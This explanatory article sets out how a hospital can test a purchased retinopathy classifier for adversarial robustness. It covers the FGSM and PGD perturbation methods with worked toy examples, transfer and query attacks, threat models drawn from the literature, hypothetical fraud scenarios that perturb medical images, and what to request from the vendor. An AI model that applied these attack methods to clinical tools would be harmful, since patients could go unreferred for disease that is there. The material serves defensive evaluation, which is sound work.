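# Testing the adversarial robustness of a clinical classifier without access to its training pipeline

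## What a hospital can and cannot see in a classifier it did not train

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a picture, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, and returns a diagnosis or a score. Its adversarial robustness is how well its answers stay correct when someone deliberately alters the picture to cause an error. Researchers can study this on models they trained themselves, but a hospital that buys a classifier usually can't study it that way because the vendor keeps the training pipeline. This pipeline includes the data, code, settings and starting weights (the numbers a model adjusts during training) that produced the model, and the ability to run them again. The hospital is still the defender, the organisation that answers for the tool's use, and it has to test the classifier from outside.

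### From a photograph to a referral

*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) compared two commercial tools for detecting diabetic retinopathy on 1,716 patients at a diabetes clinic in Karlsburg, Germany. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to loss of sight if it isn't treated early. IDx-DR classifies the disease as absent, mild, moderate or severe, or returns "not analysable". RetCAD returns a severity score from 0 to 5, and its maker defines scores between 1 and 2 as mild disease and between 2 and 3 as moderate. Retinopathy is commonly considered "referable" when it is more than mild, so the maker's stages put the operating threshold, the score above which the tool flags a patient, at 2.

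The researchers then tried lowering the threshold from 2 to 0.1. About two thirds of the eyes scored between 0 and 0.1, and the researchers proposed referring everyone above 0.1 to an ophthalmologist. With the same model, sensitivity (the share of patients with referable disease whom the tool flags) rose from 70.4% to 93.6%, while specificity (the share of patients without it whom the tool does not flag) fell from 93.9% to 69.1%. In the screening scheme they modelled, referrals rose from 369 patients to 766. The threshold also affects attacks, since a person who wants to hide a diseased eye must now push its score below 0.1 instead of below 2. How much harder that is depends on how sharply the score responds to small changes in the image.

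A hospital has no such choice with IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*). *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports its US trial, which the company funded and which used a locked version with a pre-set threshold. The system flagged 173 of 198 patients with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and gave a negative result for 556 of 621 without it, a specificity of 89.5%.

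Screening programmes differ in how they act on a classifier's output. *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), a review for the UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC), examines a proposal for England. Under it, a human grader would check every photograph that the software marks as positive or ungradable, along with a random 10% of the negatives. The grader would therefore see every false alarm but only about one in ten missed cases, and the rest would go unchecked until the patient's next appointment a year or two later. When UK NSC (2026) opened a consultation on the evidence in May, it did not recommend automated grading, though Scotland already uses software to check photographs first.

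Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased eye scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. For example, if two diseased eyes score 3.1 and 0.4 and two healthy eyes score 0.6 and 0.05, the diseased eye scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. RetCAD's AUC at Karlsburg was 0.915.

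An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the score still carries information, but it mostly ranks healthy eyes above diseased ones. An attack can produce this because it pushes each image away from its correct answer. The defender can't fix this by reversing the scores, since that would ruin the results for every patient with an unaltered photograph.

### Adversarial examples and the limit on each pixel

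An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the model errs although the correct diagnosis has not changed. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, write it as

x̂ = x + δ, with f(x̂) ≠ y and d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, f the model and δ the change. The distance d is usually the largest change to any single pixel, so the perturbation limit ε caps how much each pixel may change. This limit is meant to keep the image's medical content intact. Painting a haemorrhage out of a photograph also changes the model's answer, but it changes the medical evidence too. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) treats that as a separate kind of manipulation.

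A value of ε can't be interpreted without knowing the intensity scale of the images. Bortsova and colleagues settled on 0.02 for images rescaled to run from −1 to 1. That scale is two units wide, so 0.02 is 1% of it, or about 2.5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) uses limits of 2, 4 and 8 out of 255 when it attacks a model that answers questions about medical images, so the earlier limit of 0.02 is near the low end of these.

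To use this small allowance well, an attacker needs to know which way to push each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) reads the direction off the model:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The sign of its gradient ∇ₓL at each pixel shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the loss. FGSM uses only this sign and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

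Suppose a toy model takes four pixels with values 120, 64, 200 and 90 on the 0–255 scale. It computes a score by multiplying them by 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, adding the results and subtracting 43. The score is 1.8, and the model flags anything above 0. The eye is diseased, so the loss rises as the score falls. FGSM with ε = 2 darkens the pixels that have positive multipliers by two grey levels and brightens the others by two, which gives 118, 66, 198 and 92. The score drops by 2 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 2.8, to −1.0, so the model no longer flags the image.

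Applying the same four changes to the wrong pixels, darkening the first two and brightening the last two, lowers the score only to 1.0, and the patient still gets a referral. Bortsova and colleagues ran this check on real retinal photographs, shuffling each perturbation across the image to make what they call control noise. Their models had an AUC of 0.86 on untouched images, 0.85 with the shuffled noise, and 0.44 with the same noise unshuffled. A colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values that can be changed, so individually trivial changes can add up to a large effect.

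Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and looks again after each one:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y)) )

The step size is α, and the projection Π limits each pixel's change from its original value to at most ε. With α = 1, the first step changes the toy image to 119, 65, 199 and 91, where the score is 0.4 and the model still flags the image. The second step changes it to 118, 66, 198 and 92, and the model no longer flags it. A third step would move every pixel three levels from its original value, so the projection would limit the change to two. PGD has no advantage here because the toy model's gradient always points the same way. In a neural network, the gradient's direction changes as the image changes, so PGD recomputes it at each step.

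### What goes missing with the training pipeline

Both formulas need the gradient, and the gradient needs the weights. Suppose the vendor hands those over. The defender still lacks the best-known remedy, adversarial training, which Dong and colleagues write as a problem inside a problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part searches for the permitted change to each training image that most increases the loss. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average loss on those changed images (E stands for the average over the training data). This requires suitable data and the freedom to change θ. A hospital with the weights and many labelled photographs could attempt it, but would then be running a different model from the one tested in the trial.

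*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports how models performed against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with ε at 4/255. Some models relied on nonrobust features, which are patterns that predict the diagnosis but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) fell to 0%, while adversarially trained models kept between 57% and 74%. On pneumonia X-rays, an adversarially trained model scored 84% on clean images and 74% under attack. None of the five datasets consists of colour photographs of the retina, so these figures don't transfer to a retinopathy tool.

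The defender also lacks the data to build a good surrogate, a model that an evaluator without the weights can train and use to compute attacks to try on the classifier. Bortsova and colleagues found that such attacks worked much less well when two models of the same design were trained on data from different patients. RetCAD's maker trained it on the public Messidor collections and on proprietary clinical images. An outsider can get the public images but has to guess at the proprietary ones, so its attacks will probably be weaker than those of someone who has seen all the training data.

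The hospital also has to take claims about how the model was made on trust. IDx-DR combines separate detectors for haemorrhages, microaneurysms and other lesions, and Abràmoff and colleagues write that this design makes it more robust to small perturbations. They base the claim on earlier work. *Susceptibility to misdiagnosis of adversarial images* (Shah, 2018) compared networks that judge the whole image with hybrid systems built on lesion detectors, and found the whole-image networks significantly more susceptible. Other things being equal, that is a reason to prefer the lesion-based design, but a hospital can't infer from a comparison of two classes of algorithm how robust the product on its own server is. The trial reports accuracy on ordinary photographs, and the company does not release the source code.

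### Labels, scores or weights

How much of this the defender can make up for by testing depends on what the tool gives back.

IDx-DR provides only labels, so the evaluator submits an altered photograph and checks whether the category changes. The evaluator can count errors, and so measure sensitivity and specificity at the vendor's threshold, but can't detect near misses. A change that brings a diseased eye to the edge of the threshold looks the same as one that had no effect. Testing is also harder in practice because IDx-DR requires four photographs per patient and may reject some altered images on quality grounds before they reach the diagnostic part. At Karlsburg, it rejected the images of 25.5% of patients for this reason.

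Scores show when an alteration comes close to changing the classifier's decision. If an alteration lowers a RetCAD score from 2.9 to 2.2, the patient still gets a referral, but the evaluator has learned that further changes in that direction are worth trying. Scores also let the defender calculate an AUC and repeat the analysis at a threshold it chooses.

An evaluator who has the weights but not the training data can compute exact gradients and run FGSM or PGD on the target model itself, which is far more informative for finding weaknesses. The weights still don't show how the model was made, and they may not cover every part of the product. Bortsova and colleagues assume that the altered image goes straight into the network, but a deployed tool may first resize or reject it. An attack that works on the bare network therefore needs to be retested on the installed device.

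*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, ranks access to outputs alone as the weakest form of access to a trained model, but argues that auditors need at least this much because it yields evidence about the specific system in use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that such access is not enough for a rigorous audit. The two positions are compatible, and both seem to apply to a hospital, which needs to query the installed tool but can take only weak reassurance from a clean result.

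### Why a failed attack proves little

Evaluators usually report robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every attack tried. Suppose a hospital tests 200 photographs and the tool classifies 180 correctly when they are unaltered. A first attack fools it on 60 of those, which leaves 120, or 60%. A second attack fools it on 50, including 20 that the first attack did not, so robust accuracy drops to 100 photographs, or 50%. A third attack could lower the figure or leave it unchanged, but could not raise it.

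The hospital wants to know the classifier's true worst-case accuracy, which is the share of photographs that no permitted change can turn into an error. Nobody can measure this by trying every change. If each of the 786,432 values in a photograph may move by up to two grey levels either way, each has up to five possible settings, which gives up to five to the power of 786,432 candidate images. An attack selectively tries a tiny fraction of them. When it fails to cause an error, the photograph counts as correct even if a damaging change exists, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy.

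The bound strictly holds only for the photographs in the test, so it is an estimate for future patients, and an imprecise one if few of the test patients are ill. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study from Liberia, reports a sensitivity of 90.9%, based on detecting 10 of 11 patients with the disease. One more miss would have lowered it to 81.8%. A single eye would change the result of an attack test on 11 diseased eyes by just as much.

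A successful attack is therefore much stronger evidence than a failed one. A single altered photograph proves that the weakness exists if the change stays within ε, the correct diagnosis remains the same, and the classifier no longer flags it. A failure may mean that the model is robust, or that the attack took too few steps or started from a poor surrogate. Bortsova and colleagues add that too small an ε makes a model look more robust than it is. A more elaborate attack is not always stronger. On their retinal photographs, with attacks computed on a surrogate and ε at 0.02, PGD lowered the AUC to 0.56, while the simpler FGSM lowered it to 0.44.

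The choice of surrogate mattered even more. Bortsova and colleagues attacked retinopathy models that had been pretrained on ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs, and had an AUC of 0.94 on clean images. The attacks lowered the AUC to 0.86 when the surrogates had a different architecture and random initial weights, and to 0.00 when they had the same architecture and ImageNet pretraining as the targets. At 0.00, the models ranked virtually every diseased eye below every healthy one. The target models, test photographs and ε were the same in both cases.

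## Writing the threat model

A threat model describes the attacker that a classifier is tested against. Without one, an AUC under attack means little, whether it is 0.86 or 0.00. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide the threat model into assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They want these stated so that a claim of robustness is falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could prove it wrong. "Our retinopathy tool withstands adversarial attacks" fails this requirement because it doesn't specify which alterations count as attacks. Blacking out the photograph would refute the claim if every alteration counted, but the hospital could dismiss any successful attack afterwards as unrealistic, which would make the claim impossible to refute.

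### Goal, capability and knowledge

Bortsova and colleagues give a compact example of a threat model. Their attacker's goal is to cause any misclassification (an untargeted attack), rather than one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). The attacker can alter only the finished model's input images, has to keep the changes subtle or invisible, and cannot query the model or see its weights. The researchers varied whether the attacker knew the architecture, the development data and the type of starting weights.

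A hospital could copy most of this, but the goal needs more thought. When a tool only decides between referral and no referral, each image has a single wrong answer, so untargeted and targeted attacks are equivalent. The direction of the error still matters. As Carlini and colleagues point out, people who defend a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. In screening, the equivalent error is a diseased eye that gets no referral, and an attacker who wants that has no reason to alter photographs of healthy eyes. Bortsova and colleagues attacked images of diseased and healthy eyes together, so their AUCs measure the effect of an attacker who wants to corrupt a whole clinic's results. The relevant figure for altered photographs, at the hospital's own threshold, is sensitivity if the attacker wants to hide disease and specificity if the attacker wants extra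 procedures to bill for.

An attacker's ability to change images is also separate from their ability to learn about the model. A technician at the image archive might be able to alter every photograph without seeing any of the classifier's results. A clinician at another hospital with the same product can see plenty of results but can't alter images of this hospital's patients.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), lists six attacker capabilities in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. An attacker may control the training data, the model, the source code or the test data (here, the photographs that reach the finished tool), and may have query access. The sixth, "label limit", is whether someone who tampers with training images can also choose their labels. An adversarial example requires control of the test data, and query access helps the attacker make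 a good one. The other capabilities are mostly used for other attacks, such as a backdoor, where someone plants a pattern during training that later triggers a chosen answer. A hospital without the training pipeline can do little to rule out a backdoor, and altering photographs within a small ε does not test for one. The threat model should therefore exclude these attacks by name, or someone may later take a good result as evidence that the training data were clean.

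NIST also distinguishes attacks by what they damage. An adversarial example is an integrity violation because it causes the tool to make a wrong prediction. Other attacks aim to block access to the tool or extract private information from it, and a hospital would need different tests for those.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box attackers

A white-box attacker knows the target model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and may or may not be able to query the model. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture or the training dataset but not the weights.

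Researchers use these labels inconsistently, which can make a result look more alarming than it is. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) attacked a classifier that correctly classified 91.0% of unaltered retinal photographs. PGD with the model's own gradients lowered its accuracy to 0.00%, and what they call a black-box attack lowered it to 0.01%. But they computed the second attack on a separately trained model with the same architecture, and Bortsova and colleagues note that the two models also shared their training data. By the definitions above, this was a grey-box attack, because the attacker knew nearly everything except the weights. It doesn't show that someone without that knowledge could do the same to a commercial tool.

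NIST distinguishes white-box from grey-box attackers differently. Its white-box attacker also knows the training data, while an attacker who has only the model and its parameters is grey-box. Someone who copied the weights off a hospital server would therefore be grey-box, but could still run FGSM and PGD at full strength, so "white-box" seems the more useful name. The threat model should list what the attacker has, because the label alone is too ambiguous.

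### Refining "black-box"

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and finds that their assumptions differ widely. It sorts the attacks along four axes.

The first axis is query access, meaning whether the attacker can submit images to the classifier and see the results. An attacker without it has to send the final image without first testing it on the classifier. With query access, the attacker can use each result to adjust the next attempt, though cost, rate limits or fear of discovery may restrict the number of attempts. An attacker who has the product on their own hardware can query it without limit, even if the weights are encrypted.

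The threat model also records how detailed the tool's output is. A tool may return only a label (as IDx-DR does), scores for the few most likely classes, or scores for all of them. RetCAD's single severity score gives an attacker roughly as much information about a referral decision as a full set of class scores would. Returning only a label may not protect a tool. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong attack to use the score of the top class and allowed it 100,000 queries, but an existing attack that used only labels mostly did better. An attacker can ignore extra information, so the result is probably due to researchers having neglected attacks that use the top score.

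The other two axes describe the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. Quality depends on how much the data overlaps with the kind of data the target model was trained on (not at all, partly or completely). Quantity is whether the attacker has enough data to train a decent surrogate. An outsider attacking RetCAD has partial overlap through the public Messidor photographs. Quantity is no obstacle, because one public diabetic retinopathy collection from the competition site Kaggle has 88,702 photographs.

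Suya and colleagues measure overlap by comparing the populations from which the images come, so two samples from one population count as "complete" overlap even if they share no image. Bortsova and colleagues' attacks lost strength across two samples of this kind. A threat model should therefore record whether the attacker has the same images or only similar ones.

Pretrained models also make it harder to grade attackers by the data they hold. Someone who downloads a finished retinopathy classifier benefits from its training data without holding that data, so an attacker with no photographs may be better equipped than one with thousands of the wrong kind. Suya and colleagues therefore grade such an attacker on the data used to train the downloaded model.

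Three levels of data quality, two of quantity and four kinds of access (no queries, or queries with one of three levels of output) make 24 combinations. Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them, including every combination in which the attacker has plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target's. They think this may be the most relevant situation in practice, and it also describes an outsider who attacks RetCAD with public photographs. The lack of published attacks shouldn't reassure a hospital, since it only reflects what researchers had tried by 2023.

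NIST's scheme partly overlaps with the four axes. It separates attacks that read scores from attacks that read only labels, and treats transfer from another model as a further method. It does not grade the attacker's data, although it mentions attackers with data distributed like the training data as an example of grey-box knowledge. Suya and colleagues would call these attackers black-box. The two schemes work well together because a hospital can use NIST's list to state which attacks it has left out and the four axes to describe the attackers it has included.

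### From the camera to the score

An attacker also has to reach the photograph, and what they can do with it depends on where.

A camera operator controls the image before any file exists. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an ophthalmologist who fixes a patch to the lens so that another company's software classifies every eye as diseased. They tested patches by adding them digitally to the test images. Patches computed on a separate model of the same architecture lowered accuracy on retinal photographs from 91.0% to 3.9%. Control patches, made from the real photographs that the model had classified most confidently, lowered accuracy only to 78.5%. A patch on a real lens would have to work through the camera's optics, which they didn't test, and a human grader who opened the photograph would probably notice it.

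Some physical changes are harder to call fraud. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers et al., 2019) points out that rotating an image to a specific angle can be enough to fool a neural network, and that a dermatologist can in theory hold the camera at any angle.

Once the camera has saved a file, someone can make the pixel-by-pixel changes of FGSM and PGD. The photograph typically travels to an archive using DICOM, the standard for storing and exchanging medical images, whose designers did not have cybersecurity in mind. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images openly accessible on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. The figure is better evidence that outsiders can collect images than that they can alter them, because access to read a file does not imply access to replace it. One way to expose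 a replacement is to store a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, at capture and compare it with the hash of the file that reaches the classifier. This would reveal a change in the archive but not a patch on the lens, because the original file already contains the patch.

Preprocessing software crops and resizes the photograph, so an attacker who alters the file before this step needs a change that survives it. An attacker who controls the preprocessing, whether at the hospital, at the vendor or at a cloud service between them, can give the network exactly the pixels they want. Researchers who feed altered images straight into a network therefore assume the attacker has this greater control, often without saying so.

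An adversarial example may be pointless at the end of the path, because a person who can edit the stored result can type in a different score. Similarly, a person who can replace files could submit a healthy patient's photograph under a sick patient's name. Finlayson and colleagues (2018) note that retinal images are often as individual as fingerprints, so software could catch the swap by comparing the photograph with earlier ones of the same patient. A small perturbation would pass that check. For each point on the path, the hospital should write down who has access and whether they have an easier way to get what they want than an adversarial example.

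### Who would have a reason to do this

Finlayson and colleagues looked for people with an opportunity and an incentive to manipulate a classifier. One of their cases builds on a Florida dermatologist who received 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If an insurer required a classifier to confirm that surgery was necessary, such a doctor could perturb the images to get the answer he wanted. He could choose borderline moles, where a human reviewer would struggle to say that the classifier was wrong. An insurer obliged to pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier confirmed retinopathy could perturb mildly positive photographs to pay for fewer operations. A company running a cancer drug trial could perturb the scans used to measure whether tumours have shrunk.

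Some attackers would have motives other than greed. In the later article, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues describe a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid and adds specially chosen phrases to the record so that an insurer's algorithm will approve the prescription.

These cases are hypothetical and were written mainly with American fee-for-service medicine in mind. Most of them depend on a classifier deciding who gets paid. In a public screening programme where no payment depends on the result, the billing motives would be much weaker. Other motives could remain, since Bortsova and colleagues list blackmail and ransomware among the risks of a breach.

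The best evidence for the motives is upcoding, in which providers bill for a more expensive service than the one the patient received. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues call it rampant. It shows that people manipulate what goes into a payment system when money depends on it, and that they have much easier methods than computing gradients. Finlayson and colleagues expect fraudsters to escalate gradually, first submitting images of other patients' moles and turning to invisible perturbations only after insurers start to check identities.

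The same authors wrote in March 2019 that cutting-edge adversarial attacks "have yet to be found in the health care context". Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019), where two of them worked, said that adversarial examples had yet to make a significant impact "in the wild". Bortsova and colleagues also described the manipulation of medical classifiers as a future possibility. These statements don't cover the period since. Even a continued absence of reported attacks would be limited reassurance, because a successful attack leaves the hospital with a normal-looking photograph and a wrong result, just as an ordinary mistake does. Without a hash or a copy of the original, the hospital may never learn which occurred. It therefore has no sound basis for estimating the probability of an attack.

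### Three attackers for one retinopathy tool

Suppose a hospital uses a tool like RetCAD with its operating threshold set to 2. The three attackers below all want the tool to leave eyes with referable disease unflagged. The job descriptions and the query limit are illustrative.

| | Outsider with public data | Insider who can query | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it might be | Someone who has broken into the image archive | A clinic employee with a login to the tool | A former engineer at the vendor, or a thief with a copy of the model |
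| Where they alter the photograph | In the archive | Between the camera and the upload | Wherever they can gain access, which the weights do not provide |
| Knowledge of the model | A guess at the architecture and starting weights | The same guess, plus what the scores reveal | Architecture and weights |
| Queries | None | 1,000 per photograph, with scores | Unlimited, on their own copy |
| Data | Public retinal photographs, with partial overlap | The same, plus the hospital's own photographs | Photographs to attack; no training data needed |
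| Type | Black-box | Black-box | White-box |
| Likely method | Transfer from surrogates | Query attack, or transfer from a surrogate trained on the tool's scores | FGSM or PGD on the model itself |

An outsider's guess about the target model's design may be good enough to build an effective surrogate. Finlayson and colleagues observed in 2018 that nearly all of the most successful published medical image classifiers started from one of a small set of ImageNet models. In Bortsova and colleagues' experiments, adversarial images made with ImageNet-pretrained surrogates lowered the AUC of pretrained retinopathy models from 0.94 to 0.24, even though the surrogates had a different architecture from the targets. Those surrogates were trained on the same photographs as their targets, so an outsider without the vendor's proprietary images should expect a smaller drop. If the vendor has published the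 architecture, the outsider becomes a grey-box attacker.

For the insider, 1,000 queries is a reasonable starting limit, because NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than that to evade a classifier. This figure is for image classifiers in general, and evading a retinopathy tool may take more. It also matters whether the limit applies to each photograph or to the whole attack. The insider can also use the queries to train a surrogate, by submitting the hospital's photographs and using the tool's scores as the labels that the insider's data lacked.

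The three can also work together. A former engineer with the weights may know someone who can replace files in the archive, and neither could carry out the attack alone.

From the middle column, the hospital could write the following statement:

> An employee can alter retinal photographs before upload, changing each pixel value by at most 2 on the 0–255 scale. The employee can submit 1,000 altered versions of each photograph and read the scores, but does not have the classifier's weights. The attack succeeds if an eye with more than mild retinopathy no longer scores above 2.

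One such photograph of an eye that the tool flagged before the alteration would prove that the tool does not withstand this attacker. If an evaluator succeeds only by changing pixels by three levels, the hospital learns something useful, but this does not disprove the claim as written. Carlini and colleagues insist on this distinction because without it, defenders could never know what they had promised.

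### The most capable attacker or the most likely one

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give an attacker with full access. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (2023), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and 2021. All 16 used white-box attacks. Only five also tried a more realistic setting, four with grey-box attacks and one through a query interface. Ghamizi and colleagues accept that white-box tests show the worst case, but they call access to a particular hospital's model and dataset "unrealistic". They also report that conclusions about robustness can change when the attacker knows only the dataset, or nothing. Dong and colleagues likewise consider black-box attacks a more significant real-world threat to diagnostic tools.

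Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to assume that the attacker knows the whole system. They allow a defender to keep some information secret, provided it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Cryptographic keys meet both conditions. The weights of a clinical model seem to meet neither. Replacing them means training and validating a new model, and the attacks NIST lists include model extraction, in which attackers use queries to learn about a model.

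They also argue from logic. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so if R is the true worst-case accuracy against each kind of attacker,

R(white-box) ≤ R(grey-box) ≤ R(black-box)

A classifier's true accuracy is at least as high against weaker attackers as against the strongest one, so high accuracy against a weak attacker does not guarantee high accuracy against a strong one. Measured accuracy can depart from this order because some defences distort the gradients, which makes a gradient-based attack fail where a query-based attack would succeed.

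Their remaining argument applies even to a hospital that no one wants to attack. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an attacker searches for it deliberately. If a strong attacker finds nothing, random variation in the images is unlikely to cause failures either. But a model that is easy to attack can still perform well under ordinary noise, as Bortsova and colleagues' retinal models did with the shuffled perturbations.

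The two positions are fairly close. Carlini and colleagues say that the purpose of a test should shape its method. They expect testing a spam filter whose attackers can't access the model to be very different from testing the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision. NIST recommends white-box attacks for testing against worst-case adversaries, but also calls black-box attacks "the most practical".

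Finlayson and colleagues' white-box PGD attack lowered accuracy to 0.00% for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images. This is good evidence that someone with the weights could defeat any of the three models, but a buyer can't use it to compare their robustness. Under the grey-box attack, accuracy was 0.01%, 15.1% and 37.9% respectively, but these differences depend on the surrogate, and a better one might have erased them. A hospital should therefore report white-box and grey-box estimates separately, each with its attacker, and avoid averaging them into one score.

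A hospital without the weights can't run the white-box test. If the attacks it can run fail, that doesn't show that the tool is robust against realistic attackers, because the hospital's access depends on what it bought and an attacker may have more. The attacker may have worked for the vendor, or may use the same product at another clinic, where this hospital's query limits don't apply. They may also have more time. Suya and colleagues found that some transfer attacks succeed more often when they run for longer, so an attack that fails in an afternoon might succeed over a weekend.

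The hospital also has advantages that many attackers lack, including reliable diagnoses for its photographs and permission to submit as many as it likes. Its query tests may therefore be stronger than any the outsider could run, though its transfer tests are weaker than a former engineer's.

Bortsova and colleagues trained both the targets and the surrogates, so they knew everything about them and could decide what to withhold from their simulated attacker. A hospital has to simulate knowledge that it doesn't have. It can partly do so by building surrogates with several architectures and kinds of starting weights and reporting the most damaging result, which stands in for an attacker who guessed correctly or had inside help. Simulating an attacker who has the real weights requires a test on those weights. Unless the vendor runs that test or allows someone else to, the hospital should enter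 "not tested" for that attacker.

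## Getting information and tests from the vendor

If the vendor cooperates, a hospital can replace some of its "not tested" entries without access to the training pipeline. Some useful requests are for a single fact, such as the name of a network. Even a test that uses the weights can be run while they stay on the vendor's servers.

### What to ask for

The least demanding request is for the name of the pretrained backbone, the network the vendor started from. An evaluator who knows it can start a surrogate from the same weights, and Bortsova and colleagues' attacks did the most damage when the surrogate and target shared their starting weights. The vendor should name the exact release, because several groups have published different weights for the same architecture, such as ResNet-50.

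The vendor should also list the public datasets it used for training. The evaluator can train surrogates on those images but should keep the images out of the test set, since a classifier may do better on photographs it was trained on than on photographs of new patients.

Preprocessing details can determine whether an attack works. Suppose the tool shrinks a photograph from 2,048 by 2,048 pixels to 512 by 512 by averaging each block of four by four. If an attack brightens half the pixels in a block by two grey levels and darkens the other half by two, the changes cancel out, but moving all 16 in the same direction shifts the average by the full two levels. An evaluator who knows the resizing method can therefore choose one change per block and colour, which cuts the number of values to search from 12,582,912 to 786,432. Without this information, the evaluator may see a long attack fail and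 wrongly conclude that the classifier is robust.

Many tools also filter images for quality before classifying them. Casper and colleagues point out that someone who can only query a system can't study its input filters separately from the rest. If the vendor provides a test copy with the filter switched off, the evaluator can find out whether the classifier itself withstands an attack or only the filter stopped it.

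For a tool that returns labels, the vendor can provide the raw score behind each label. The score should be unrounded, because rounding to one decimal place would turn both 2.34 and 2.31 into 2.3 and hide an attack's progress.

A test instance is a separate copy of the tool that accepts unlimited queries and writes nothing to patient records. Simulating an insider who sends 1,000 queries for each of 200 photographs takes 200,000 queries. At one query every two seconds, they would take more than four and a half days, and a commercial service might block the account long before then. The copy has to match the live tool, and the evaluator can check this by sending the same unaltered photographs to both and comparing the scores.

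Short of the weights, the most informative thing a vendor can offer is an interface that returns gradients. The evaluator submits a photograph with its correct label and receives the gradient for every pixel value, while the weights stay on the vendor's server. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. Without it, estimating a single gradient by changing each value of a 512 by 512 colour photograph in turn would take 786,433 queries, including one for the unaltered photograph. Practical query attacks need far fewer because they use a rough estimate.

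Vendors may worry that gradients reveal the model. Gradients do reveal the four-pixel toy model in the first section, because the gradient of its score is the list of its four multipliers. A deep network reveals much less per query, but Casper and colleagues warn that people can sometimes reconstruct a model from information other than its weights. They suggest letting the developer object to particular requests and have someone adjudicate. The vendor could also return only the sign of each gradient, since FGSM and PGD use nothing else. The evaluator would then lose the gradient's size, which helps show when an attack has gone wrong.

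Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement that uses a mock model. The evaluator gets full access to the mock, develops the attack on it and then submits the attack to run on the real model.

A vendor that refuses all of this can still run a white-box test itself or let an independent laboratory run one on its premises. Casper and colleagues compare such visits to the International Atomic Energy Agency's on-site inspections of nuclear facilities. A vendor that tests its own product has a reason to choose weak attacks, and a laboratory it selects and pays has some reason to please the vendor. The hospital can limit the problem by agreeing on the threat model and the attacks before the test starts.

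A hospital should also ask for each photograph's final score. The laboratory should push each score as low as it can, because an attack that stops as soon as the score drops below 2 might leave an eye at 1.9, which is of little use to a hospital with a threshold of 0.1. Every customer that runs the same version could then use the results at its own threshold and share the cost.

### Whether queries are enough

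Casper and colleagues wrote about audits of AI systems in general, and many of their examples are language models. Their argument starts from the fact that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, which is also why a failed attack is weak evidence. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and their guesses tend to miss unusual failures such as adversarial examples.

Queries can also mislead when the developer knows the test cases, because it can correct the system's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. If a hospital sends the vendor every adversarial photograph it has found, the vendor might train the next version on them, and the improvement the hospital then sees may not extend to new attacks. The hospital should keep some of the photographs back.

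An auditor who has the model's weights can use its gradient directly. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of this, because the attacker either uses a different model's gradient or estimates the gradient from many queries. The difference between attacking with and without the weights can be large, as it was for the skin classifier that Finlayson and colleagues attacked.

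With the weights, testers can also run latent space attacks, which alter the numbers inside the network instead of the pixels. Casper and colleagues cite work on vision models in which robustness to these attacks indicated robustness to altered images. A failure is harder to interpret, because the altered numbers may be ones that no permitted change to a photograph could produce. Casper and colleagues also discuss fine-tuning a model to bring out abilities that its developer tried to suppress, but this is much less useful for a classifier that only grades retinal disease.

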